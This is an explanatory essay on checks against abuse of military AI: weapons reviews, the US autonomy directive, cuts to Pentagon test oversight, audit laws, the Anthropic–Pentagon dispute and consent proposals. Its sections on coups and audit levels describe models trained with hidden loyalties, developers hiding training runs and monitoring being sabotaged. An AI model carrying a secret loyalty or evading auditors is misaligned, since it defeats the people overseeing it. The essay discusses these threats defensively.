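# Third-Party Audits, International Consent and Verification as Safeguards Against Abuse of Military AI

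## What counts as abuse of military AI, and who could check for it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use. Some of it is built into weapons that find and attack targets on their own, but much of it is software that recommends targets, plans operations or sorts through intelligence. Each state currently decides for itself whether its military AI is lawful and whether its forces have misused it.

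Critics of this arrangement have proposed three safeguards. A third-party audit is an examination against a stated standard by a body independent of both the developer and the user. A consent requirement bars a state from deploying or using a system until specified other states agree. Verification means collecting and assessing information to judge whether a state is keeping a treaty. (Computer scientists also use the word for proving that software meets its specification.) No treaty in force applies any of these specifically to military AI. How much each would help depends on what the system does and how its owner might abuse it.

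### What armed forces use AI for

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists command and control, intelligence, autonomous vehicles, logistics, training and office work among the military uses of AI. Military AI also includes software that forecasts when a truck needs a new gearbox, which nobody proposes to inspect. The worry centres on autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the general-purpose models that companies now supply to armed forces.

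Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy known as Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends after a particular tank formation is semi-autonomous, but one that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the directive does not count choosing a type of target as selecting a target. Diplomats still disagree about what the definition should cover, such as whether to limit it to "lethal" weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes these seemingly technical disputes to states' interest in how many weapons a future rule would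 apply to.

The best-known wartime case is disputed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had picked its own target, the manufacturer has said that an operator must press the button, and outsiders have never settled the matter. Meanwhile, the United States is reorganising its forces around drones and robots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Planners intend it to be operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

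A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. By the officers' account, the human added very little, but because a human approved each strike, Lavender falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for widening the definition to treat the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

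The newest military AI systems are general models, the large commercial models behind chatbots, which companies supply under military contract and staff can use for almost any task. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the January raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation is not public. That same month, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "fully autonomous weapons" means. General models are also hard to examine because the same model can summarise intercepted messages one day and rank targets the next.

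### Three kinds of abuse

Abuse of military AI means using it for unlawful attacks in war, for repression or the seizure of power at home, or for aggression against other states. Malfunction is a separate problem, such as when a software fault causes a drone to hit a bus. Ordering an attack on the bus would be abuse, and so would flying the drone over a town despite knowing about the fault.

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. An army could break these rules with AI by, for example, setting its software to flag people as militants on very little evidence. The victims are mostly civilians, along with fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. Survivors, hospitals, reporters, UN investigators and researchers with satellite images can often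 see the damage from an attack. But any record of whether a person or a program chose the target, and of what the person knew, is in logs that the attacker holds. An investigator who obtained the logs might still struggle, because the opacity of AI systems can hinder inquiries into alleged violations, as Persi Paoli and colleagues warn. They also think AI could improve compliance, for instance if planners build assessments of civilian harm into their software.

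Repression is harder for foreigners to see and easier for them to ignore. Its victims are the state's own people: protesters, minorities, opposition politicians or, in a coup, everyone who had a vote. In some countries the army already does police work and guards the border, so it could readily use systems bought for war against people at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the main reason for concern. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, especially soldiers, who can refuse. If machines do the soldiers' work, the soldiers' cooperation is no longer needed.

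Among outsiders, domestic ones such as courts, legislators, journalists and staff at the companies that supply the software are best placed to notice repression, provided the government leaves them free to speak. International talks have mostly focused on other issues. The main forum on autonomous weapons, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), concentrates on the laws of war. Bruun and colleagues report that when the General Assembly held separate consultations in New York in May 2025, many governments welcomed the chance to discuss human rights outside armed conflict, including in law enforcement.

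Aggression is the use of armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter. It harms the attacked state and its population. The attacked state will notice without outside help, but only once the attack is under way. Its allies' satellites may detect preparations such as massed vehicles, but are much less likely to detect new software. AI matters to aggression chiefly because it could reduce the attacker's losses, especially deaths among its own soldiers. An examiner who looked only at the weapons might find nothing wrong, since an army can fight an unlawful war with lawful weapons.

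### How states check their own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this weapons review alone and need not publish the result, and only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a standing procedure for it. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the article, a state need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A review can therefore establish that a weapon has lawful uses, but it gives very little indication of how the state will use it.

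Once a weapon is in service, officers in the chain of command give the orders, supervise the use of force and punish violations. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command. This works fairly well against a lieutenant who exceeds his orders, but it doesn't protect against unlawful orders from the top, where repression and aggression usually originate.

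The United States, which has not joined the protocol, runs its own legal reviews and adds a more demanding procedure for autonomous weapons. Under the Department of Defense directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service they must agree again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the research chief. Among other things, they have to confirm that:

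- the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator;
- engineers have tested it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- trained operators can switch its functions on and off;
- lawyers have reviewed it against domestic and international law.

Later software changes go back for testing.

The directive has broad exceptions. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks need no senior approval if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, such as stand-alone software that recommends targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

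This procedure is serious, and the people who run it have security clearance, test data and the power to stop a weapon, all of which outsiders lack. But they all work for the government whose weapon they are reviewing. Even the working group that advises the senior officials is limited to federal employees and serving military personnel. The directive's guidelines also have a narrow aim, which is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A commander who deliberately targets civilians breaks the law of war, which the directive requires commanders to obey, but the senior review was designed to catch faulty weapons and would probably not detect such abuse.

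Outsiders cannot easily tell how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review, which meant either that no programme had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) still knew of no weapon that had been reviewed under the original 2012 version, and an official at a briefing that January declined to discuss individual systems. There was still little public information when DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* in 2026.

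Officials' summaries of the policy are also unreliable. The official quoted by NOTUS also said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appears nowhere in Pentagon policy and that the directive bans no autonomous weapon. The revision did not change this. The senior officials can approve a weapon that attacks without further intervention by an operator.

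On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter what would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. The deadline for the update fell on 3 September, and the January 2023 text remains the last version known to be public.

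Trump's order also weakens an existing outside check, the supplier. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, interprets the order as inviting AI companies to work more closely with the Pentagon if they comply with its demands. There is a fair argument for the rule, since no army wants a vendor to switch off its software mid-battle and a company has no democratic mandate to veto a military operation. But Anthropic was one of the few parties outside the government that knew enough about a military system to object to how it was used, and the order provides no replacement.

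To prevent abuse at home, Trump's memorandum forbade the national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismissed such assurances as lip service. The memorandum does end, as these orders usually do, with a clause that bars anyone from enforcing it in court against the government or its officials.

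Congress may write some of these safeguards into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules in June that stress human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require operators to be able to shut down systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior", while the directive mentions only unintended behaviour. The bill's wording is a real improvement, but the Secretary of Defense would still be responsible for ensuring that its requirements are met.

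### The military exemptions in civilian AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires an independent body to assess some high-risk systems before they can be sold, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators' main reasons were that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. In practice, this leaves checks on military AI to Article 36 weapons reviews and the chain of command.

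A company that sells one general model to hospitals and armies must still comply with the Act, because the model's purposes are not "exclusively" military. The Act places no obligations on an army that uses the model for defence. A European regulator could therefore examine the model but would have no authority over a targeting cell that relies on it.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. It does not cover national defence. It is a little stricter about national security, which includes much of what a government might do against its own population. A state need not apply the convention to these activities, but it must still conduct them in line with international law and human rights and with respect for democratic institutions. The convention leaves the state to judge whether it has done so.

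### Three safeguards applied to one drone

A remotely piloted armed drone might fire only when its pilot has picked a target and given the command. A software update could then let the onboard computer recognise vehicles and fire by itself, with no change to the airframe, camera or missile.

The Department of Defense directive covers this case. An autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one needs senior approval before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. The Pentagon would therefore know about a US drone of this sort, but everyone else could easily miss it, because the officials who approve the update or waive the review serve under the same secretary as the forces that want it. Each of the proposed safeguards would involve a different outsider in checking.

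| | Who checks | When | Against which rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | An independent body with access to the software, test results and logs | Before the update enters service, and after later updates or a suspect strike | A stated standard, e.g. that a human picks every target | A finding, which stops the drone only if some law or contract gives it that effect |
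| Consent requirement | The other states that the rule names | Before the update enters service | Whatever the agreement lays down, which may let a state refuse for any reason | Without agreement, the state may not deploy the update |
| Verification | Treaty inspectors, or other parties with their own satellites and intelligence | For as long as the treaty is in force | The treaty's text, e.g. a ban on autonomous attacks on people | A judgement that the state has broken the treaty, and whatever response the others choose |

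An audit is the most technical of these and the closest to what the Pentagon's testers already do. The auditor could check whether the drone distinguishes tanks from buses and, after a strike that killed civilians, could compare the drone's logs with what happened. A clean result would not show whether the government will send the drone against a neighbouring country or a crowd of its own citizens. Auditors also need a standard, and states have not agreed on one. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan consider human control and judgement an implicit requirement of the laws of war, while the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply.

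Requiring other governments' consent makes the decision political. A neighbour could block the update because it fears invasion, a ground no auditor could use. A rival could block it just to keep its own lead in drones. A government that hasn't seen the software wouldn't know what it was agreeing to, so it would probably ask for an audit first.

Verification depends on a treaty, because inspectors have no breach to look for if the drone's owner has never accepted a limit on autonomous attacks, however badly the owner behaves. Even with a treaty, inspectors need some way to tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one. Looking over the aircraft is not enough, because once the inspectors leave, a ground crew can load the software update that makes it autonomous.

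## Independent audits of military AI

A government can open its own drones to an auditor without a treaty or any other country's permission, so audits are the easiest of these safeguards to start. They are also the easiest to fake. A company that lets a few researchers try its model for a week may call the result an audit, and so may a ministry whose own engineers fill in a checklist. An examination earns the name only if it has:

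- independence: the people under examination do not choose, pay or dismiss the examiner;
- access: the examiner can see the non-public material that matters, such as test results and logs, and can choose what to look at;
- a standard, written down beforehand, that the system can fail;
- a finding that reaches somebody outside the body under examination, whether the public, a legislature or a regulator;
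- a consequence, so that a bad finding delays a purchase, ends a contract or starts an investigation.

Few examinations of military AI, if any, appear to have all five. The fullest design so far is civilian. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts check the safety and security claims of companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", because public material rarely shows how a company ran its tests or whether it left out bad results.

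### Model, weapon, organisation, record

An auditor of military AI could examine a model, a weapon, an organisation or a record of use. A good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Auditors test a model for dangerous abilities and check that it refuses the requests it should refuse. Brundage and colleagues warn that accurate findings about a model can still give a wrong picture of the risk. A developer keeps many versions of a model, including some adapted for a single customer or moved to that customer's own data centre. An auditor who tested the public chatbot might learn very little about the version on a classified network. The same model can also behave differently after someone relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or rewrites its standing instructions.

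An audit of a weapon covers its sensors, software and operator together. For a drone, it tests whether the drone can tell a tank from a bus in the rain and whether it stops when the operator tells it to. Military testers already do this kind of work, but their results go out of date with the next software update.

An audit of an organisation examines who approves targets, what reasons they record, and whether junior staff can object. An auditor who spent a day observing officers use Lavender would have noticed the hasty approvals that Israeli officers described, which tests of the software would not have revealed.

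Finally, an auditor can compare what a system recommended with what the operator did and what the strike hit. This is the most direct way to find abuse, but it also makes the auditor most dependent on the army, which keeps the logs and could edit them unless some technical seal prevents it.

### Auditors inside the defence ministry

Defense ministries already employ people to scrutinize their own weapons. The US Congress set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam. The office assesses whether a weapon works in realistic combat conditions before mass production begins, and its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its staff have the raw test data, but the secretary controls the office's staffing and budget.

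In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, describing part of its work as redundant and expecting to save $300 million a year. Civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The fullest account of the effects is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Its breakdown of posts by unit starts from a lower total, 89, and shows a partial recovery from 30 to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had been cancelled or merged, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

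The officers who remained told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". For about two months they also had trouble accessing test data, because the Pentagon had stopped work on a contract with the non-profit institute that managed the data. They also worried that the armed services could avoid testing by using a fast-track purchasing route. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route, according to a letter that members of Congress sent Hegseth in August, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The fast track probably appeals most to makers of drones and software, whose products change within months.

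Former officials were less alarmed when the cuts began. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), they predicted that second opinions would get worse but that weapons would not necessarily become less safe. The service branches still run their own tests, but the purpose of an audit is to provide a second opinion.

The office has also become less open. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Pentagon said would strengthen operational security. The files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the address, and the watchdog group POGO republished them. Federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, and POGO argues that the removal broke the law. The members of Congress who wrote in August asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts.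 They added that the 2026 defence act requires him to request enough money for the office to do its job, and said he had not done so. The latest official account of the office's condition dates from June, when it was still studying whether its staff could handle the work.

The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who can investigate almost anything in the department and reports to Congress. But the law lets the secretary stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, provided he tells Congress, and the president can remove the inspector general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An internal auditor can be excellent at finding a faulty drone, but I would not expect much from one when the secretary or the president is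 misusing the technology.

### Auditors outside the ministry

National audit offices are in a stronger position because they work for the legislature. GAO spent six months on its study of the test office, interviewed the staff and followed published auditing standards. It can also assess AI against its 2021 framework, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Its weakness is in getting its recommendations carried out. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, and by the following August the Pentagon had acted on none of them, according to the letter to Hegseth. The Pentagon can also keep findings from the public. In July 2026 it ruled that GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter was restricted information, the first time this had happened in two decades of such reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

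Parliaments can investigate too, and they do it best where the opposition has the right to start an inquiry. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can force a formal inquiry, so the governing majority cannot block one. Legislators can summon ministers and demand documents, but they need technical staff to interpret a targeting system's logs.

Government AI institutes have that technical staff. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, so it does not answer to the Pentagon, though both answer to the same president. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before release. Within a week the details had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*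 (2026). The tests may well have gone ahead, but outsiders no longer had the description of what the institute had agreed to do. Tests before release also cover only the model, not what an army later does with it.

Private auditors with security clearance could combine technical skill with distance from the government. But the government grants the clearance and can withdraw it, and it may also be the only customer for such audits. The institute that lost its Pentagon contract in 2025 illustrates the risk, since it could not prevent the interruption even though it held the test office's data.

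An international body would be the most independent auditor but would have the most difficulty gaining access. No such body audits military AI today. Allies that operate the same system might arrange a joint audit sooner, because they already share some secrets and each has an interest in knowing how the shared software behaves.

### How much an audit can establish

An honest auditor's report of no problems can mean very different things, depending on how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. They wrote the levels for companies, and their cost estimates are very rough.

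| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of the system's internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice | Secret systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
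| 3, high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

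Auditors could already work at the first level in January 2026, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible for now, with late 2027 as a possible date if serious investment begins soon.

The fourth level assumes that the organisation under audit has money and skill and intends to cheat. Auditors would need logs that show any tampering across all the computing infrastructure, and hardware that can prove what it is running. They would destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes, inspect buildings at short notice, interview staff, and offer rewards to employees who reported secret computing power. Several independent teams would repeat the work in case one of them was corrupt or incompetent. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and intend it for uses such as checking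 an agreement between the United States and China.

For a defence ministry, this would mean letting outsiders into classified data centres without warning, and it is hard to imagine any major army agreeing to that soon. A ministry might accept something like the second level, where auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. That assumption is reasonable if the concern is a careless contractor, but not if it is a government that plans to use its drones against its own citizens. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since even the highest estimate is a small fraction of the price of one fighter jet.

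### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

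From 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework and assesses its internal controls. The developer then sends a redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy with a summary. The developer has discretion over the redactions, which it can make for reasons that include trade secrets and US national security (DLA Piper, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

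This is a real audit because the auditor has good access and someone outside the company receives the findings. But it is weakened because the company chooses and pays the auditor and writes most of the standard.

The Illinois law will apply to companies that supply armed forces, because its thresholds depend on the size of the model and the developer's revenue, regardless of the customer. It almost certainly does not cover what the armed forces do with the product, because the audit concerns the developer's compliance and the US Constitution prevents a state from regulating the operations of a federal department. California's law, on which much of the Illinois law is based, also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor might examine a version built for the Pentagon if the company's safety framework covers it, but the company could redact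 that part of the public report on national security grounds.

A defence ministry could close some of this gap through procurement. Before signing a contract, it can demand an outside audit, a right to inspect logs, notice of every significant update and a new test after each one. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in government procurement, with especially strong ones for defence and health. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government launched in 2023, takes a related approach in *Responsible by Design* (2025), which urges states to build legal and ethical responsibility into military AI throughout its life. Purchasing conditions work well against a supplier that cuts corners but do little to prevent abuse by the ministry, which can waive them. A legislature concerned about abuse would do better to attach the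 same conditions to the ministry's funding.

### The supplier as a check

Until an army has an auditor, the company that built its AI may know more about it than any other outsider. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how much influence this should give a company.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei,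 Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised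 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that date, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

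The Pentagon's case rests partly on democracy, since no voter approved Anthropic's list of forbidden uses. The list is also vague. If, as Tan argued, nobody can agree on what a fully autonomous weapon is, a supplier and a commander could easily disagree during an operation. The court majority's worry about Claude's design is more specific and harder to answer. A supplier that trains the model can change its behaviour in ways the buyer may not notice. Outsiders distrust an army's AI because it is opaque, and that opacity also gives the army a reason to distrust its supplier.

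Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining to sell something is not a veto, since the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. The company also knows better than its customer where the model fails. And requiring only that uses be "lawful" may offer little protection, because legislators have not yet considered what AI can do with large collections of data about citizens. The designation went well beyond a lost sale, because it also affected other contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand.

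These positions conflict less than the lawsuits suggest, since a person can consistently believe both that elected officials should decide how the military fights and that the Pentagon should simply have ended the contract and bought another model. Either way, a supplier is a poor auditor. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, writes its own standard, and may see little of what happens on a classified network. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public, so that judges and legislators could take it up.

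### Audits against a seizure of power

A private company's objections would matter even more if a government, or somebody inside it, tried to use military AI to take power. In their paper on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why machines could make soldiers' cooperation unnecessary. They are also concerned about less visible dangers: somebody might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while seeming to serve the state, or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself.

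They want auditors to search for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that trained it, with several independent groups trying to make the model misbehave. They also want security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from tampering. They say developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts. Governments should build expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and should buy military AI from several providers so that no single provider controls too much of the force.

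Most of this is sensible, but more suppliers mean more models to audit, and a hidden loyalty in a model may be very hard to find. The choice of auditor is also especially important here. A president who plans to stay in office illegally can dismiss an inspector general and shrink a test office, so those bodies are likely to fail when the country needs them most. An audit office that works for the legislature has a better chance, especially if it starts years before any crisis and regularly checks who can change the instructions of armed systems. If one person could redirect every drone in the army, an auditor should be able to discover that in peacetime, when legislators could still act.

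### The argument and the objections to it

The general case for auditing military AI depends on five premises:

1. Armed forces and their suppliers have reasons to overlook or hide faults and misuse in their own systems.
2. Outsiders cannot find most of these problems from public information.
3. An independent examiner with good access can find a useful share of them.
4. Findings, or the fear of them, change what officials do.
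5. The benefit is worth the money, the delay and the risk to secrets.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. GAO's record supports the third, at least for audits of organisations, since it documented in six months what the Pentagon had not explained to Congress in a year. The fourth is the weakest. The Pentagon was able to leave 13 recommendations untouched because it faced no consequences for doing so. An audit would be much harder to ignore if a purchase or a budget depended on it. Whether the fifth holds depends mostly on secrecy.

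Armies have good reasons for secrecy. If an audit report reveals that a drone mistakes a certain pattern of paint for empty ground, an enemy who reads it can use that pattern to hide. But testers and GAO staff already handle classified material, and other industries have ways to let outsiders examine secret material without taking it away. Auditors can work on the army's premises and equipment, each seeing only part of the system. Software can also let an auditor test a model without seeing it and without showing the owner the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, though so far only on small systems that were not in real use. The full findings could go to a legislative committee and a summary to the public. The harder problem is that officials can also classify a finding because it embarrasses them, so somebody outside the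 ministry needs the power to overrule them.

Another objection is that the army would soon capture its auditors. Few people have both security clearance and technical skill, and many of those who do once worked for the military or its contractors and may hope to do so again. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes remedies including waiting periods before anyone moves between auditor and industry, public disclosure of financial ties, and payment from a source other than the organisation under audit. It also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. These measures would help, but they were designed for a market with many clients. Where the state is the only client, the legislature would have to appoint and pay the auditors, and someone other than the defence secretary would have to control their clearances.

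The most serious difficulty is that a technically sound system can still be used for abuse. A good audit result could make things worse if a government cited it as proof that its conduct was lawful. Audits of organisations and of their records of use partly address this problem. They can reveal that a unit lowered the evidence it required before a strike, that officers approved targets faster than they could have read the files, or that the police borrowed a military system to follow protesters.

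Independent audits do not help much against abuse that follows the rules of the organisation committing it. A war of aggression could have flawless records showing that the right person signed every order and that every target was checked. A neighbouring country that fears such a war would want a say before the army deploys the AI system, but an audit does not give it one.

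## Requiring the consent of other states

A consent requirement would give a frightened neighbour a say before another state deploys a new weapon. It could take four forms:

- a moratorium, under which states deploy nothing until they have agreed on an international framework;
- case-by-case approval by an international body;
- shared physical control, so that neither of two states can use the weapon alone;
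- a supplier's right to refuse particular uses of what it has sold.

Many critics of autonomous weapons go further and want a complete ban. The last three forms have their clearest precedents in nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

### A moratorium until states agree

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings when he wrote *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). In it, he urged the Human Rights Council to ask every state for a national moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", his name for autonomous weapons. The moratorium would cover at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use, and would last until states had agreed on a framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to propose a framework within a year.

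His main reason was that nobody knows much about a weapon's dangers before it exists, and afterwards the people who have invested in it may be powerful enough to prevent any control. He recalled that armed forces first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once that offered an advantage. He also put the burden of proof on the states that wanted to deploy autonomous weapons.

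Governments discussed his proposal on 30 May 2013. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the campaign group Article 36, describes this as their first debate on such weapons in an international forum. More than thirteen years later, no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and several armies have gone ahead with such weapons without one.

Under the proposal, each state would have declared its own moratorium and could have ended it at any time, a weakness that better diplomacy might not have fixed. The moratorium also had no end date, so a government that wanted a permanent ban could get most of what it wanted by stalling the talks. A government that ignored the moratorium could also gain from stalling, as long as its rivals were holding back. Heyns was also generous about what counted as a moratorium. He praised the 2012 version of the US directive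 as "a form of moratorium", although it let senior American officials approve an autonomous weapon without asking any other country.

### A licence from an international authority

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up on certain conditions. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that might endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Inspection would be fairly easy, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. Violators would face severe punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

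This proposal went much further than asking an international body to approve a drone, but it is the clearest case of a great power suggesting that states should need a licence from an outside body for a military technology.

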